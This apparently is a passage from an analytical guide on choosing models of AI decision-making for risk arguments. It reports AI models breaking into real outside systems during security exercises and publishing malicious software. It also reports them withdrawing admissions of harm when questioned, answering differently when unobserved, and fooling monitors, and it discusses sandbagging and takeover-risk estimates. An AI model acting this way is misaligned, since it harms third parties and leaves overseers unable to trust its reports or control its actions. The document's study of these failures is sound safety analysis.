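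The kind of task may explain part of the gap. Training works best where software can check the result, as in programming, and an agent can use the same checks to find and fix its mistakes. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

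A plan to deceive overseers or gain power over months is closer to the second kind of task, because an agent can't run a test to find out whether its overseers suspect it. Horizons measured on programming tasks probably overstate the length of such plans that current agents could complete. The overstatement will shrink if developers find ways to train models on work whose results are slow or hard to check.

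## Choosing the assumption for a particular analysis

Before choosing a model of rationality, an analyst should find out which parts of the argument depend on how the AI makes decisions, because an uncertain measurement, such as the length of the plans an agent can carry out, matters only if the conclusion depends on it.

1. Decide what the analysis is for. It may forecast what a particular system will do, describe where growing capability leads, or set a worst-case bound. "Will this coding agent ignore a shutdown request?" calls for a forecast. "How much could it delete with its present permissions?" calls for a bound.

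2. List the premises and mark those that depend on how the AI chooses. A quick test is to imagine an AI with the same abilities and permissions that picks among its options by rolling a die. "The agent can reach the payment system" would still be true. "The agent will leave the payment system alone" might not be, so it gets a mark. Premises about people need the same test, since "the overseer will read every alert" assumes something about how overseers choose.

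3. Rerun each marked premise under the other three models, with the same goals, options and information each time. If the goals change along with the model, nobody can tell which of them changed the conclusion.

4. If the conclusion survives, keep it and leave the model of rationality out of the wording.

5. If it doesn't survive, choose by evidence on the kind of system at issue. The best evidence comes from the same model or a close relative, with the tools, instructions and length of task it will have in use. Choices in a one-shot matrix game are a poor substitute.

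6. Report the sensitivity. Say which premise fails under which model, and at what value of λ, *k* or the cost of effort.

The last step needs more than an average. Suppose that, according to some argument, a maximiser has a 90% chance of taking a harmful action and a resource-rational system has a 5% chance, and the analyst thinks the two kinds of system are equally likely. The average of 47.5% is fine for placing a bet, but it leaves out the most useful fact, that finding out how much effort the action takes could move the estimate by more than 40 points in either direction.

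The table gives the main changes for the three arguments.

| | Expected-utility maximiser | Level-k reasoning | Quantal response | Resource rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Takes any net advantage, however small | Whether it seizes a shared resource depends on the assumed level 0 | Small advantages barely affect its choice, large ones do | Seeks power if planning repays the effort, or from a learned habit |
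| Deception | Deceives whenever that pays, and passes tests it can recognise | Switches between complying and deceiving as *k* rises | Sometimes slips in tests, and sometimes deceives when that doesn't pay | Honest where lying takes too much effort, less so at high stakes |
| Coherence | Assumes what the argument sets out to prove | Coherent preferences, possibly false beliefs about others | Coherent utilities behind inconsistent choices | Some incoherence can be the best it can afford |

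Each row keeps the AI's goals the same. In a real case, uncertainty about the goals can matter more than any difference between columns.

### Ideal agents in bounds and in forecasts

An analysis that only bounds what agents can do can assume they are ideally rational without claiming that real agents are. Suppose 20 copies of an agent can each pay out up to $500 a day without approval. Together they can pay out at most $10,000 a day, whatever they want and however they choose. A company that can afford to lose that much doesn't need to know how precisely the agents choose or how deeply they reason.

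The $10,000 figure depends on a complete list of options. It is wrong if a copy can raise its own limit or talk a clerk into raising it. Assuming that the AI is a maximiser won't reveal the mistake, because the calculation covers only the options the analyst wrote down. The analyst should use the effort saved on modelling how the AI chooses to look for missing options.

A worst-case bound can also be too loose to use. If an agent has permission to rewrite all of a company's software, the worst case is losing all of it, which tells the company nothing about whether the agent is worth having. The company then needs a forecast, and for that the ideal-agent model has to be judged against the other models on evidence. A developer that wrongly expects a flawless schemer will spend its safety budget on catching concealed plots, and may be poorly prepared for an agent that openly writes out a reckless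 plan.

There is little evidence to support forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. This lack of evidence is a good reason to prefer a bound to a forecast when a bound is available and practical.

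### When a limit stops holding

Many reassuring arguments rely on the AI being unable to do something, so the analyst should ask who has a reason to remove that limit. Training on small games helped a model with larger ones, a random-number tool let models randomise, and extra computation lets an agent make more attempts at tasks where it can check its own results. Developers have commercial reasons to want all three, so a limit that makes an agent less useful probably won't last.

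People can also remove a limit without changing the model. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* separates three ways in which risk grows with capability:

- More capable AIs are more likely to work against their developers without the developers noticing, especially if the AIs can do more reasoning that nobody can read.
- People use them more, give them wider permissions and check less of their work.
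- They are better at gaining power or causing damage if they try.

These effects multiply, so if each one doubles, the risk rises eightfold. Tests of the model by itself will miss the part of that increase that comes from wider use.

Redwood Research guesses how much the risk grows as AIs become more capable, for companies that make no special effort against hidden misalignment. AIs that triple the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for AIs just able to automate the research completely. Redwood Research acknowledges that these numbers are very uncertain, but if they are even roughly right, an argument that is sound at the lower end could be wrong by a factor of a hundred at the upper end.

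An argument that relies on a limit should therefore include an expiry condition. The analyst names the limit and the measurement behind it, then lists the events after which the limit should be measured again, such as another round of training, a new tool, a larger computing budget or wider permissions. An expiry date alone is weaker, because a developer can make any of these changes before that date.

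### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security exercises. These are separate from the UK AI Security Institute's incident described earlier. In each exercise, a model had to find hidden information on a fictional company's systems and was wrongly told that it had no internet access.

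Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched a fictional company's. An internal research model broke into systems near its target, then stopped when it recognised a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up when its exercise became impossible, but the command to do so didn't work, and it then broke into a third party's machine. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

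Suppose an analyst had to judge beforehand whether these exercises were safe for outsiders. That calls for a forecast, and a natural argument has three premises:

- The exercise has no connection to outside systems.
- If it does have one, the model will notice.
- A model that notices will stop.

If the AI chose its actions by rolling a die, that wouldn't affect whether the connection existed, but the AI might not notice the connection, or might notice it and not stop. The analyst therefore marks the premises about noticing and stopping.

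A maximiser's behaviour depends on its goals. Suppose carrying on adds 1 to the agent's utility, and harming a real outsider subtracts 20. The agent carries on while it puts the probability that the target is real below 5%, and stops above that. If it values only solving the exercise, evidence that the target is real won't change its behaviour unless that evidence also suggests that the attack won't lead to the answer.

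A quantal responder that cared about outsiders would stop more often as the evidence mounted, with some lapses throughout. A resource-rational agent might not bother to check whether its surroundings were real, but it should use any evidence it comes across without effort.

Level-k reasoning applies only if the analyst treats the organisers of the exercise as the other player. If a level-0 organiser leaves connections open by accident, a level-1 agent treats an unexpected connection as a possible mistake, but if a level-0 organiser opens only what the exercise requires, the agent treats everything it can reach as part of the exercise.

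Anthropic tested several of these possibilities by restarting the recorded runs from chosen points with edited evidence. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the internet was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead with the plan in about 45% of reruns, with or without those signs.

This is hard to reconcile with a quantal responder that cares about outsiders. A chooser that goes ahead 45% of the time is close to indifferent, which is where logit probabilities are most sensitive to changes in payoffs. If λ is 1, lowering the value of going ahead by one unit would cut the rate to 23%.

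This behaviour is easier to reconcile with a maximiser, because "it might be real" can mean a probability of 2%. Mythos 5's estimates were about that low. In one exchange it put the probability at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when a researcher asked why it was proceeding anyway, though it had learned nothing new. Across the cases in which it admitted possible harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time. As in the UK institute's incident, the stated belief looks more like an excuse for the action than a cause of it, which none of the four models would predict.

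Lack of ability doesn't explain the failure. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged that 79% of the outputs likely came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The effort of checking doesn't explain the failure either. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions without systematically testing whether its surroundings were real, and a few tests would have added very little work. The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens on the question, and in reruns of that stretch it reached the wrong answer 75% of the time.

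When told unambiguously that the repository was on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped trying the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It may have stopped out of concern for outsiders, but an agent that valued only the exercise would also drop a route once it learned that the route led out of the exercise.

Reminders give clearer evidence against assuming an agent with fixed utilities that uses all its information. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the scope of the task came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. It could still read the reminder and its options had the same payoffs, so such an agent should have stopped equally often. However, in the second case the edited record showed the model already ignoring the reminder for three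 turns, which may itself have encouraged it to continue.

Opus 4.7 behaved more like a maximiser, if we assume it valued having permission. It acted against the real company in 69% of reruns with the original evidence, and in 67% when a registration record showed that the business was several years old. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved reading data rather than altering it. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Yet the model questioned ownership or permission on its own in only 1.5% of reruns. This is consistent with an agent that assumes the organisers give it access only to what the exercise needs.

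The case of the internal research model shows that one good outcome can be luck. In reruns from the point where the model had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions if each stretch of ten were independent, but it might never have stopped if its decisions were correlated. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

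No single model of decision-making, with one setting, predicts all of this behaviour. It fits better with a narrower forecast that an AI deep in a long task tends to continue unless it has very recently received an explicit signal to stop. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal what had happened. The incidents are therefore better evidence of reckless persistence than of deceptive alignment. However, Mythos 5 was somewhat sensitive to its audience, admitting possible harm in 27% of answers that it thought operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise.

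The forecast also has to specify the situation. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and it found three of the incidents, comprising six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In simulated exercises that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so their rate in a real setting could be quite different.

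An analysis that seeks only a bound doesn't need these rates. Cutting an exercise off from the internet protects outsiders from all of these models, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The first premise to fail concerned the internet connection, which had nothing to do with how an AI chooses, and testing the network would have been far easier than predicting Claude's behavior.

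### A conclusion that depends on limited capability

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

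Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several kinds of premise in its argument. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (broadly, abilities to work against their overseers unnoticed). It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

A premise that a model can't do something passes the die test, because no agent, maximiser or otherwise, can carry out a plan beyond its abilities. METR's main reason is a premise of this kind, so an analyst can keep it without settling how Claude chooses. A premise that the model wouldn't try something gets a mark and needs evidence like that from the security incidents.

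Evaluators infer a lack of ability from poor performance, but performance also depends partly on what the model chooses to do. A maximiser that expected its developers to restrict a capable model might fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A resource-rational model might fail because the test gave it too little reason to make an effort. Even a premise about what a model can do therefore assumes something about how hard it tried during the test. Evaluators can make that assumption safer by giving the model good tools, ample compute and training on similar tasks.

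The tests may also be too easy. In June, before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its own hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model still sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it pursued poorly chosen measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement is reasonable and draws on several kinds of evidence, but it is weaker than a measured upper bound.

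Such conclusions also go out of date quickly. METR published its review of the misalignment argument on October 20, about three months after the date the argument applied to. If the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal estimates, that length grew by about 85% in between. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic lists a possible sudden change in capabilities or propensities with scale as a limitation of its case.

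A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited capabilities in agreeing that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk. That evidence about Opus 4 does not support the same conclusion about Mythos 5, whose capabilities had to be measured separately.

Once the limit no longer holds, the developer needs a different argument. It could show that its safeguards would hold against a maximiser, or it could forecast that the model won't try to cause harm. Jurkovic and colleagues didn't think Anthropic's report was adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and after seeing material withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Redwood Research expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high. If so, there may be a period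 when the risk is low mainly because the model's capabilities are limited, and developers should use that time to build the next argument.

### Common errors and their signs

- Calling any behaviour utility maximisation, the problem that Shah raised. The sign is that the analyst would call Mythos 5 a maximiser whether it had pressed on or stopped.

- Treating a fitted parameter as a fixed trait. Mythos 5's rate of obeying one reminder fell by more than half within three turns, so it has no single rate of obedience to report. Be suspicious of any λ, level or compliance rate that comes without the payoffs, instructions and tools behind it.

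- Assuming a strategic AI in one premise and a clumsy one in the next. An optimist may grant that a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, then count on it to write its plans where overseers can read them. A pessimist may cite an agent's blunders as evidence of danger, then credit it with a flawless plan of a hundred steps. Abilities are uneven, so a real system could combine foresight with carelessness, but the analyst needs evidence for the combination. The sign is that the AI becomes more or less capable whenever the conclusion requires it.

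- Taking a model's word for what it believes. After Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which attributed the attacks to a belief that the targets were simulated, the company decided that it should not have made such strong claims from Claude's own statements. Some of its automated monitors had the same weakness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the setting was simulated. The sign is that nobody has tested whether changing the belief changes the action.

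- Modelling the AI carefully and the people not at all. In such an argument, no overseer misreads an alert and no engineer leaves a connection open.

- Picking the model of rationality after seeing where it leads. An analyst who treats one system as a maximiser and a similar one as a shallow reasoner, with no measurement that separates them, has probably done this. Writing down the choice and the evidence for it before rerunning the argument makes the error easier to catch.
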